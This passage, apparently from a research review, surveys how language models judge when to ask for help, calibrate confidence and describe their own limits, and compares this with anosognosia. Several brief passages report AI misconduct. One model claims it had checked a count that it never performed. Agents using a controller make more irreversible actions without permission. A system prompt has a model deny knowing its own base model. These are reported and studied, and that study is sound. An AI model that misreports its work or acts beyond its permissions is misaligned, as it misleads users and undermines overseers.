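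A technique called conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a decision about whether to ask. Suppose the robot's owner wants it to choose correctly at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers collect 400 example situations, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct step in each, and find a cut-off *k* that slightly more than 85 per cent of those probabilities reach. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option for which

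*f*(*y*) ≥ *k*.

If exactly one option remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. The correct step will be among the remaining options at least 85 per cent of the time, as long as new situations resemble the examples. (The researchers set the cut-off a little more strictly to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, still met the target of 85 per cent, but it needed help in 86 per cent of situations, compared with 67 per cent for Google's PaLM 2. A worse confidence signal therefore leads to more requests for help, not more mistakes. In an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct step 62 per cent of the time without help and 87 per cent with KnowNo. With a simpler rule, which added up the options' probabilities until they reached a set total, the robot needed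 help in 81 per cent of situations to do as well.

KnowNo doesn't distinguish an unclear request from missing knowledge. Both bowls may remain plausible because the owner didn't say which one she meant, or because the model didn't account for the danger of metal in a microwave. The guarantee also covers only the choice of step and assumes that the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, the robot completed the task 76 per cent of the time, and some of its failures came from physical limits that KnowNo doesn't assess.

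The method also doesn't consider how much trouble it is to help the robot. The owner sets a success rate, and the robot asks for help as often as it needs to reach that rate, even if the interruptions are more trouble than the mistakes they prevent.

### Asking at a guaranteed loss

You et al. added penalties for seeking help. They gave seven open models, with roughly 2 to 32 billion weights, 2,291 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For each question, the model could answer or consult an expert under 54 sets of terms, which combined three levels of expert accuracy (60, 80 and 95 per cent), three fixed penalties for consulting and six penalties for waiting, from 0 to 1.5 points.

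All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident in their answer. When there was no penalty for waiting, they consulted the expert on 38.3 to 97.9 per cent of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0 to 52.0 per cent of the tenth they were most confident about. This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that an internal signal guides such choices.

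The models did much worse at taking the terms into account. When the penalty for waiting is 1.5 points, asking always scores worse than answering alone. The seven models still asked in 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of these cases, averaged over the fees and expert accuracies. The next table compares the models' responses to two milder changes in the terms with what the consultation rule implies, given each model's confidence.

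| Change in the terms | Implied change in asking | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accuracy rises from 60 to 95%, with free help | +42.0 to +72.4 points | −4.3 to +5.6 points |
| Charge for waiting rises from 0 to 0.1 points | −15.6 to −10.1 points | −0.6 to +14.4 points |

Making the expert much better hardly changed how often the models asked for help, and four of them asked at least 12 percentage points more often when asking carried a penalty. The wording may partly explain this. When no points were at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased asking in five of the seven models, by up to 23.0 percentage points. Any mention of the expert's reply may draw attention to the option of asking, regardless of the penalty.

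The researchers also copied activations from a prompt with a small charge into the same question without one. In two of the three models they examined this way, copying the activations at the position of the figure for the charge reproduced the shift towards asking. The models were evidently processing the figure, but it pushed the decision in the wrong direction.

Poor self-knowledge can't explain these errors. In a separate task without any quiz question, the prompt stated the model's own chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost. All seven models could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5 per cent of the time, yet they chose the better action in only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of cases. Always choosing the same action would have scored 50 per cent. When the prompt gave the expected score of each action, the models were right in 83.4 to 99.7 per cent of cases. In the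 quiz itself, however, adding a table of expected scores to one version of the prompt made the models' own answers less accurate by 5.6 to 35.6 points in the three models tested.

Two features of the experiment probably made the models look worse than they otherwise would have. You et al. switched off the models' reasoning mode and read each decision from the first token of the response, so the models could not work through whether asking was worthwhile. They also selected models that asked on between 5 and 95 per cent of questions when an expert with 80 per cent accuracy was free, which excluded any that almost never ask. The fault was common but not universal in a wider test of 46 models, where 28 clearly asked more than 5 per cent of the time when asking guaranteed a loss, and 16 asked more than half the time. Models can also undervalue help, as in Ackerman's Delegate Game, where some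 hardly ever used it even though it was free.

### Learning the terms

You et al. fine-tuned three of the models, adjusting their weights with further examples, to consult the expert when the terms and the models' own confidence made that worth more than relying on their own answers. On new questions, this training reduced regret, the expected points a model loses by choosing the worse option, by 59 to 87 per cent, depending on the model and the training method.

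More than half of Qwen3-4B's improvement may not have depended on the price or quality of help. In a control experiment, the researchers trained one copy of the model on prompts whose stated price and quality came from other examples, and so gave no guidance about the right choice. Its regret still fell by 56 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a copy trained on the correct values. The control copy could have improved simply by learning a better overall rate of asking for help.

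Training also made the models less consistent. An expert with 80 per cent accuracy and a fee of 0.1 points is worth exactly as much as one with 90 per cent accuracy and a fee of 0.2, so a model should treat them alike. Before training, the models gave differing decisions in 5 to 10 per cent of groups of equally valuable offers, and afterwards in 11 to 31 per cent. The increase is partly a side effect of responding to the terms, since a model that ignores them can't be inconsistent about them. The copy trained on mismatched terms, for example, had an inconsistency below 1 per cent. The trained models do respond to the terms, but they don't reliably combine accuracy and fee into a single value.

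### Average accuracy as a substitute for confidence

If a model has difficulty combining the figures, a program outside it can do so. In another experiment, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions or passed them to Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64 per cent of the time. You et al. kept all the answers fixed and let a simple rule choose between each model's answer and Qwen's. Using each model's stated confidence, rescaled to match its accuracy, the rule scored 0.180 to 0.273 points per question more than the models' own choices. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well, gaining 0.185 to 0.276 points.

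The second rule used a model's average accuracy, which doesn't vary by question, so it made the same choice for every question that model faced under the same terms. If a model is right half the time, the rule has it always consult when there is no deduction for help, because 0.64 with help is more than 0.5 without it. When consulting deducts 0.2 points, the rule has it never consult, because the score with help falls to 0.44. Even without information about individual questions, the rule recovered what the models had lost through their own choices.

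These results don't show that confidence on individual questions is useless. The waiting charges went up to 1.5 points, so under many of the terms one action was right for nearly every question and a finer estimate couldn't help. The confidence signal was also crude. It was based on a rating from 0 to 9, and one model's rescaled confidence was the same for every question. A better signal should matter more when help is worth about as much as the model's average answer. Still, a developer who has tested a model once can make most of these choices for it, using general knowledge of its abilities, which Toglia and Kirk distinguish from awareness during a task.

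### Thresholds for handing decisions to people

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied eight models that could hand decisions to a person. The decisions concerned hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film recommendations. The table gives each model's implicit threshold, which is the stated accuracy at which it handed over half of its decisions.

| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
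| GPT-5 | mini 53%, nano 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B 56%, 397B 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B 85%, Mixtral 8x7B above 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick 92%, 3.3 70B above 100% |

A threshold can exceed 100 per cent because it comes from fitting a straight line to a model's handover rates. For Llama 3.3 70B, the line is still above one half at a stated accuracy of 100 per cent, so the model tends to hand over decisions however high the stated accuracy is. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't specify costs, but replacing one model with another could greatly change the number of applications a lender's staff have to review.

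The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a model's average. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80 per cent and its actual accuracy was 78 per cent, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment.

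In a fifth set of decisions, six of the models had to choose whom a driverless car should save in an accident. They handed over 68 to 98 per cent of these dilemmas when the prompt stated an accuracy and 71 to 100 per cent when it did not. This looks more like a habit, because the subject alone seems to have triggered the handover, as in situational compensation.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as a handover, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. They counted how often the models made the better choice between acting and handing over.

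| Prompt or setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs added | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B used the costs only when it could reason at length. This makes it more likely that You and colleagues' models would have lost fewer points with their reasoning mode on.

Fine-tuning on worked reasoning had a much larger effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to work out the error rate from the stated accuracy and multiply it by how many times worse an error is than a handover. If the stated accuracy is 91 per cent and an error is four times as bad as a handover, the expected loss from acting is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 handovers, so the model should act. If an error is twenty times as bad, the expected loss is 1.8 handovers, so it should hand the case over. The training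 covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments. The model then chose correctly in every test case about films, which the training had not covered.

However, the prompt stated the model's accuracy, and the researchers used that figure to define the correct choice, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing anything about its own competence. When they removed the figure, the trained model followed the same steps but made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. Its choices were still right about 84 per cent of the time overall, because the exact figure hardly matters when the relative penalty for an error is extreme. When an error was four times as bad as a handover, only 48 to 68 per cent of its choices were right. The model learned a way of weighing errors against handovers that carries over to new subjects, but it would need self-knowledge to estimate the accuracy it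 uses.

### A controller that chooses for the agent

Another approach is to measure what help is worth by trying it. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent, here a language model that acts through tools, carries out tasks for a user. At 1,036 points in these tasks, they saved the state of the environment and tried each available type of action from exactly the same place. The agent could ask the user, look something up, make a change that can be undone, or make one that can't. After the forced step, the agent finished the task in its own way, and the researchers scored the result as

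success − cost of the interaction − critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required permission.

Unlike an ordinary task record, these 3,115 outcomes show both what happened after the agent's action and what would have happened if it had acted differently, so they directly measure whether asking would have been worth it for that agent. The researchers used them to train a separate small model, SURE-Act, to predict the result of each type of action. SURE-Act then passes the agent an instruction on which type to take next, and the agent's weights stay unchanged. This is external compensation, like the daughter putting the notebook in front of her mother.

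With agents based on three sizes of Qwen3, SURE-Act raised the average score on new kinds of task by 0.022 to 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two of the three agents, the margin of error across kinds of task includes zero. The timing of the interventions mattered at least as much as their content. SURE-Act hands control back to the agent for the rest of the task once it has proposed the same type of action three times in a row. Without that rule, it intervened at 93 per cent of decision points and lowered the score on the original kinds of task by 0.071. A much simpler program that proposed one fixed type of action, about as often as SURE-Act intervened, did somewhat worse than SURE-Act, but the difference was too small to be sure of. SURE-Act helped the agents get tasks done but did not make them safer, since they made more critical errors with it than without it.

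SURE-Act recommended asking the user in only 0.36 per cent of decisions, and never at the points where asking would have been best. Liu and colleagues tested this with 24 pairs of situations in which the agent lacked the same fact. In one version the agent could look the fact up, and in the other only the user knew it. SURE-Act ranked looking it up above asking in both versions of every pair. The saved outcomes were also unstable. Repeating the process changed the best action at nearly half of the points checked, which makes it hard to learn when asking the user is worthwhile.

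## Whether limits are foreseen before the attempt or noticed during it

A step counts as anticipatory compensation only if the judgement behind it came before the attempt, but most tests of abstention record only the final reply. A model that outputs "I don't know" may have predicted from the question alone that it would fail. Or it may have attempted the question, produced two conflicting answers and then abstained, which is closer to emergent awareness.

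Researchers call the two kinds of estimate in-advance and after-the-fact confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define them as different probabilities. Write *x* for the question, *z* for the reasoning a model writes and *y* for its answer. In-advance confidence should equal

P(correct | *x*),

and after-the-fact confidence should equal

P(correct | *x*, *z*, *y*).

The first covers all the attempts the model might make at the question, and the second covers a single attempt. The stated confidence that Kumaran and colleagues measured was after the fact, because their prompt contained the model's earlier answer.

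A model that knows its exact chance of success on each question can still have a low AUROC. Suppose it succeeds nine times in ten on half of the questions and one time in ten on the other half. Its forecasts are 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, but a few attempts at easy questions fail and a few at hard ones succeed, so its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. If its success rate were the same on every question, its AUROC would be 0.5. A lower AUROC before the attempt than after it therefore does not by itself show poor foresight.

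### Predicting success on programming tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models' confidence before they attempt a task. In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt told them not to solve the task yet and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making these estimates.

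Every model predicted it would solve more tasks than it did, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude family showed a trend towards less overconfidence and better discrimination, but it started from a low level, and most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

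In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues added stakes by offering a model nine jobs in turn. Each job paid a dollar if the model solved a programming task and charged a dollar if it failed. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined each offer, with its earlier decisions, submissions and results kept in the prompt. The tasks came from a set of 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the offers at each position were worth accepting.

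If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable tasks and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per offer is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. On average, a model earns nothing if it accepts everything, declines everything or chooses at random, and 50 cents per offer if it chooses perfectly.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept far fewer offers, and by the fifth it accepted about half. Its profit rose even though its confidence separated the two kinds of task no better than before. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, though their discrimination improved only slightly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Accepting fewer offers raises profit only if a model declines more bad offers than good ones, so the models that improved must already have had some useful information, which a stricter threshold let them profit from.

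Some of this learning may be external compensation, since the models were told in the prompt that accepting a task and failing it meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful. The experiment is also limited as a test of self-knowledge, because each task was one that all the models had solved or all had failed. A model could therefore have earned the maximum by recognising only what is hard for language models in general.

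### Rational choices from inflated estimates

A model that loses money may estimate its chances poorly, or it may fail to act on a good estimate. Barkan and colleagues found mainly the first problem. For each level of accumulated profit, they identified the confidence threshold that best separated accepted offers from declined ones, and these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

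These thresholds also show that all the models were cautious, weighing losses more heavily than gains. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a threshold of 50 per cent maximises average profit. A model that accepts only above 80 per cent, for example, treats losing a dollar as four times as bad as winning one is good, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Even after a run of offers in which they could solve only half the tasks, the models on average still predicted success more than half the time.

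A model can pass this test of rationality fairly easily, because Barkan and colleagues fitted the thresholds to its decisions, so any consistent level of caution would pass. The model also wrote its percentage just before its decision, in the same reply, and an agent that isn't asked for a percentage may decide differently. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, asking models whether they needed a tool changed whether they called one.

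### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After each call, and again after the agent submitted its work, the researchers asked it how likely it was to succeed.

The researchers expected the agent's confidence estimates to improve as it became familiar with the problem. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call in only four of the ten models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped separate successes from failures, but it then rose gradually on the failing tasks too. Several of them separated the two better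 again when asked to review their finished work. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that confidence moved in the opposite direction on 100 harder software tasks. They had a second copy of the same model read the agent's unfinished record and estimate how likely the agent was to succeed. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27 per cent. The fall was not a useful sign of failure, since confidence dropped by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed.

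The prompt asked the second copy to look for signs of confusion, which may explain why its confidence fell. The second copy also had not done the work itself, so the experiment tests how well a model reviews a record, which may differ from how well it monitors a task it is carrying out.

### When a prediction comes after the attempt

A reasoning model's chain of thought is often hidden from the user. When asked how likely it is to solve a short problem, such a model can solve the problem in its hidden reasoning, check the result and then report 95 per cent. It has already finished the attempt by then, although its reply looks like a prediction. If the model gets stuck and declines, it has noticed its limit during the attempt rather than foreseen it.

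Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their first two experiments by setting the reasoning budget of such models to zero. They call the restriction a significant limitation, because the results then describe the models without an ability they normally have. It may also make the models' choices look worse, since one model in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study considered the consequences of errors only when it could reason at length.

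Researchers can leave reasoning on for longer tasks, since a model can't repair a whole software project by reasoning alone. In the third experiment, however, even the first estimate came after a tool call. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before any work began, and let the model read the project's files but not change them or run code. The model could draft a solution in its reasoning, but it couldn't test it or run the quick experiments that a careful programmer might use to judge a job.

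Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, told models not to solve the problem, an instruction that is easy to give any model but hard to enforce. Finlay and colleagues trained models to write one estimate before their reasoning and another after their answer. This fixes the order and still lets the model reason, but it shows what a model can learn to predict rather than what a model without this training foresees. Researchers with access to the network can also read a signal from it at the end of the question, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

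### Confidence before and after an answer

Kale compared the two kinds of confidence in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia, maths problems and logic puzzles. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model and subject | Before the attempt | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 |
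| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Claude's forecasts of whether it would solve maths problems were no better than chance, but it judged its finished answers fairly well. On logic puzzles, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success grew from 0.34 before it answered to 0.47 afterwards. It also got worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Writing out a solution seems to have given it false confidence on these puzzles.

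The maths result may partly be an artefact of Kale's 450-token output limit, which could have cut some long solutions short. Claude could easily have detected an unfinished answer afterwards, but it had no basis for predicting one.

Kaddour and colleagues found that all three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, with AUROCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. One model gave a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because the job required an exact name that it might not know. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised this to 82 per cent, but the solution failed. All of the AUROCs are low, so the comparison suggests poor review more than good foresight. Gemini's average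 estimate before the work was a 99 per cent chance of success, but it succeeded on 22 per cent of the tasks.

Training can make forecasts well calibrated without making them useful. Finlay and colleagues trained one version of a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before reasoning and another to state it after answering, with the same target for both. On maths problems, the first had an average calibration error of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.51, apparently because it had learned to give nearly the same number every time. The second had an AUROC of 0.79. In a smaller model, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.68 before reasoning and 0.79 after answering. The researchers attribute such near-constant forecasts to a weak training signal, so the larger model might have foreseen more with better training.

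### Foreseeing hard tasks and noticing bad attempts

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked what an agent learns when training rewards accurate forecasts of its own success. A small Qwen model carried out text-based simulated household tasks and, with every action, estimated its chance of completing the task. Because the model attempted each task several times, Hathidara could check separately whether its confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones and whether it distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task.

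Before training, the model reported exactly 50 per cent confidence with its first action on all 64 tasks in one check. After training, its confidence at the first action predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, depending on the reward, before it had received any feedback. But it became no better at telling good attempts from bad attempts at the same task. It had learned which tasks it tends to fail, but had not learned to recognise when an attempt is going wrong. In a second simulated world, training did improve the model's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones during the first three steps, so the limit may be specific to the environment.

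In the clinical pyramid, anticipatory awareness requires emergent awareness. The household agent's foresight improved without better monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the pyramid if the two abilities are related in machines as they are in people.

Hathidara also found that a rule that simply lowers its estimate at every step predicted success over whole episodes at least as well as the trained agent's confidence. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so late steps come mostly from failures. When a study pools estimates from all stages of a task, estimates that only track elapsed time can therefore look like monitoring.

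### Asking about effort

In the Occupational Therapy Anticipatory Awareness Test, therapists ask patients how difficult a task will be. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models similar questions on 38 kinds of task, but only after the models had answered the task itself. The models rated their effort, ability, confidence and four other qualities from 1 to 10. High effort ratings generally predicted errors better than low confidence did, especially on tasks that required reasoning. Ratings of ability and confidence were more informative when the model had to recall a fact.

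The researchers treat these ratings as useful signals and take no position on whether they reflect genuine self-monitoring. Larger models gave lower effort ratings on average, as expected if the ratings depend on the model as well as the task. The models gave the ratings after answering, so they provide little evidence about foresight.

In another experiment, six models were asked to reflect before answering hard questions and were allowed to decline. The table shows three of the models' accuracy on the questions they answered.

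| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 28.2% | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| Could decline, no reflection | 32.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |
| Reflected on confidence first | 35.2% | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| Reflected on effort first | 39.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% |

Reflecting on effort helped Claude most. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also score the choice to decline with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its errors that declining prevented. Claude's F1 rose from 0.32 without reflection to 0.59 after reflection on effort. However, declining every question would have given it an F1 of 0.84, so part of the rise may have come only from declining more often.

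Gemini's F1 of 0.07 after reflecting on effort implies that it declined only about 4 per cent of the questions it would have got wrong. But its ratings before answering were informative, which fits the view that systems detect their limits but fail to act on them. A reasoning model could already have worked on the question before it wrote its reflection, so the order of the written reply doesn't show whether it foresaw its limits or noticed them during the attempt.

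### Losing count without saying so

Counting makes a model's limit unusually clear. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 205 models rows of identical letters and asked how many there were. Each model counted almost perfectly up to a certain length, then failed within a narrow range. The median limit was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Dai and Fan chose counting because every letter changes the total but no part of the text records it. They hypothesize that the same weakness affects agents on long tasks.

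A model asked to count past its limit usually still returns a number without warning the user, but the prompt required a single integer with no words or explanation, so a model that followed it could not express doubt. The reasoning that models wrote before a wrong count is better evidence of whether they noticed the limit. Dai and Fan classified 697 such passages, and in 434 of them the final number could not have come from the visible work. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and answered 198, which was correct. Another, shown 37 letters, wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" and answered 36 without any visible counting, so a model's statement that it has checked is poor evidence that it did.

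Sharp limits would make counting a good test of foresight, although Dai and Fan did not ask the models for predictions. Claude Fable 5 counts reliably to about 317 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 to about 90. Before counting a row of 200 letters, Fable 5 should predict success, while Sonnet 5 should predict failure and call a program. Both would see the same row, so a general sense of its difficulty could not produce both predictions. Sonnet 5 could still copy the row correctly into a tool call, since its copies became unreliable only beyond 448 letters.

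### Predictions by newer models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked a large open model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, to read descriptions of command-line tasks and predict their success before taking any action. The researchers measured actual success over 32 attempts per task. On the easier of two task collections, the average prediction was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

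Two of the researchers' examples show how much the accuracy of a model's predictions and later judgements can vary. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18 per cent chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but afterwards it judged 31 of those attempts successful. On another task, it predicted 88 per cent and never succeeded, while GLM-5.2 made the same prediction and succeeded 26 times. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either pattern is.

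None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The improvement across Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment is a reason to test newer models before assuming they are equally overconfident.

### Separating foresight from monitoring

Prediction and monitoring are probably separate abilities in language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at judging finished maths answers than at predicting success beforehand, while the household agent learned to foresee hard tasks without getting better at noticing bad attempts. But these findings come from different models, tasks and measures. Stronger evidence would be a double dissociation, in which one model predicts well but monitors badly and another does the reverse on the same tasks.

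To test whether models foresee their limits or notice them during the work, researchers could have several models attempt the same long tasks 20 times each. Each model would estimate its chance of success before it began reasoning and again at fixed points during the attempt. The researchers would compare the first estimates with the model's success rate over the 20 attempts. They would compare later estimates only between successful and failed attempts at the same task and step, so that neither task difficulty nor elapsed time could explain a difference.

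They could also replace a correct step in some of the agent's records with a mistake the same model had made elsewhere. No forecast could account for that particular mistake, so if confidence fell soon after it, compared with matching unchanged records, that would be evidence of monitoring.

A second set of runs should leave out the request for estimates, since asking can change what a model does. The agent could decline a task at the start or hand it over partway through, with a known penalty for each. If it declined the tasks it usually fails but carried on after the inserted mistakes, it would have foresight without monitoring. If it started those tasks but handed them over soon after a mistake, it would have monitoring without foresight.

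## Whether stated limitations match what systems do

A chatbot may state that it is unreliable at long multiplication and then multiply two large numbers without a calculator. The statement and the action are separate outputs, and researchers can compare each with how well the model does the task unaided. Clinicians similarly compare what patients say about a deficit with how they handle a task.

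### Four combinations of saying and doing

Here, a system admits a limit if its output states the limit. It denies the limit if its output claims the ability or gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The table's examples are invented. In each, a model has to multiply 48,317 by 92,604, a kind of problem it usually gets wrong.

| | Compensates | Proceeds unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the limit | It writes that it often gets long multiplications wrong, then calls a calculator | It writes the same sentence, then gives a product of its own |
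| Denies the limit | It writes that it can multiply numbers of any length, then calls a calculator anyway | It makes the same claim, then gives a wrong product |

Experiments have documented something close to both acting on a stated limitation and proceeding despite it. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B usually called the calculator after writing that it needed one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested reasoning models that expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave definite answers.

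Llama-3.1-8B came close to denying a limit while compensating for it. When asked in advance, it always denied needing a search engine for TruthfulQA, but Cheng and colleagues' counts imply that it searched on about 27 per cent of the same questions when given only the task. The denials and the searches came from different prompts, so no single reply contradicted itself.

AI systems often deny a limit and proceed. *Performance of the Large Language Models* gave four chatbots 237 questions from the Chinese licensing examination for nurses and asked them to rate their confidence. The chatbots gave ratings of 8 or higher for 88 to 94 per cent of their wrong answers. All four, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, are now old.

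Admitting a limit and proceeding isn't always a fault, because an error may do too little harm to justify getting help. The table also doesn't cover cases where a model states a limit it doesn't have.

### Patients who deny a paralysis but adapt to it

Some patients paralysed on one side of the body by a stroke insist that both arms work. Neurologists call this anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own deficit. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes patients who say they can grasp an object, walk or climb stairs. Even after trying and failing, they often deny the paralysis or claim to have made the movement.

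Other patients deny the paralysis in words but act as if they knew about it. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, some avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb, and others, when given a task, choose a strategy that makes sense only for someone with an impairment. For example, a patient might say that both her arms are fine but reach for the middle of a tray, where a person with one good arm would have to support it, instead of gripping both ends. Such a patient shows what clinicians call implicit awareness. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* considers this mismatch between words and actions fundamental to planning rehabilitation.

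In 2007, Nardone and colleagues tested for implicit awareness without asking patients to move. *Implicit Selective Attention* recounts that patients who were unaware of their paralysis had to respond to a target while distracting words appeared. They responded more slowly than healthy people when the words related to paralysis, but not when the words were neutral. The words about paralysis evidently meant something to them, but this doesn't show that they could use the knowledge to plan an action. The slowing could also have arisen because anyone who has just had a stroke finds such words upsetting.

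Nonverbal behaviour can also match the denial. When people move both hands at once, each hand affects the other's movement. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, explain that if a patient's healthy hand shows this effect, it must come from a motor plan for the paralysed hand, which can't carry it out. The same patient might reach for the middle of the tray and also show the effect in a drawing task, so whether her actions "reveal knowledge" of the paralysis would depend on which action the clinician observed.

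Some patients with brain injuries do the reverse and admit a deficit without adapting to it. Similarly, *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that paralysed patients claimed to have moved the paralysed limb in about a third of cases when they tried to move one arm and in about half when they tried to move both. Patients can make such claims without explicitly denying the paralysis.

### Where stated limitations come from

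Developers collect a model's pre-training text before the model exists, so nearly everything in it about language models describes earlier ones. If thousands of web pages say that chatbots can't browse the internet or do sums, a new model is likely to repeat this about itself, even if the claim is true only of earlier models, unless later training or its instructions correct it.

Developers also write guidance on how their models should talk about themselves. OpenAI publishes its guidance in the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An earlier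 version (OpenAI, 2025) was more specific, telling the model to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a framework for how the company wants its models to behave, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A user therefore can't infer from the Spec's guidance that a particular disclaimer is accurate, or that a model that gives no disclaimer has no limitations to report.

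The third influence is the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the conversation. It often lists the available tools, which can correct an outdated belief from training, but it can also lead the model to make a false statement. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this from users. The developer tells the model to say that it doesn't know what it is based on, and the Spec accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The information is in the model's prompt, so the model states this limitation only because the developer told it to. The Spec adds that a developer who misleads people in this way may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies.

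In another example from the same Spec, OpenAI rejects the reply "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" to a question about Tiananmen Square, because the model can discuss the history and is only avoiding a sensitive subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so these older examples are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking.

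Models can also make up statements about their ability, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in Ackerman's game. A model asked to assess its ability has to produce some text, whether or not the network contains anything to base an assessment on.

A stated limitation can therefore be out of date in either direction. Suppose a company adds web search to a chatbot whose training conversations all say that it has no internet access. The chatbot may say it can't look something up, even though a search call would work. If the company instead trains the chatbot with search and then sells a version without it, that version may offer to check today's news and then invent the result. In both cases, the chatbot's ability changed but its description of that ability didn't.

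### Self-descriptions compared with behaviour

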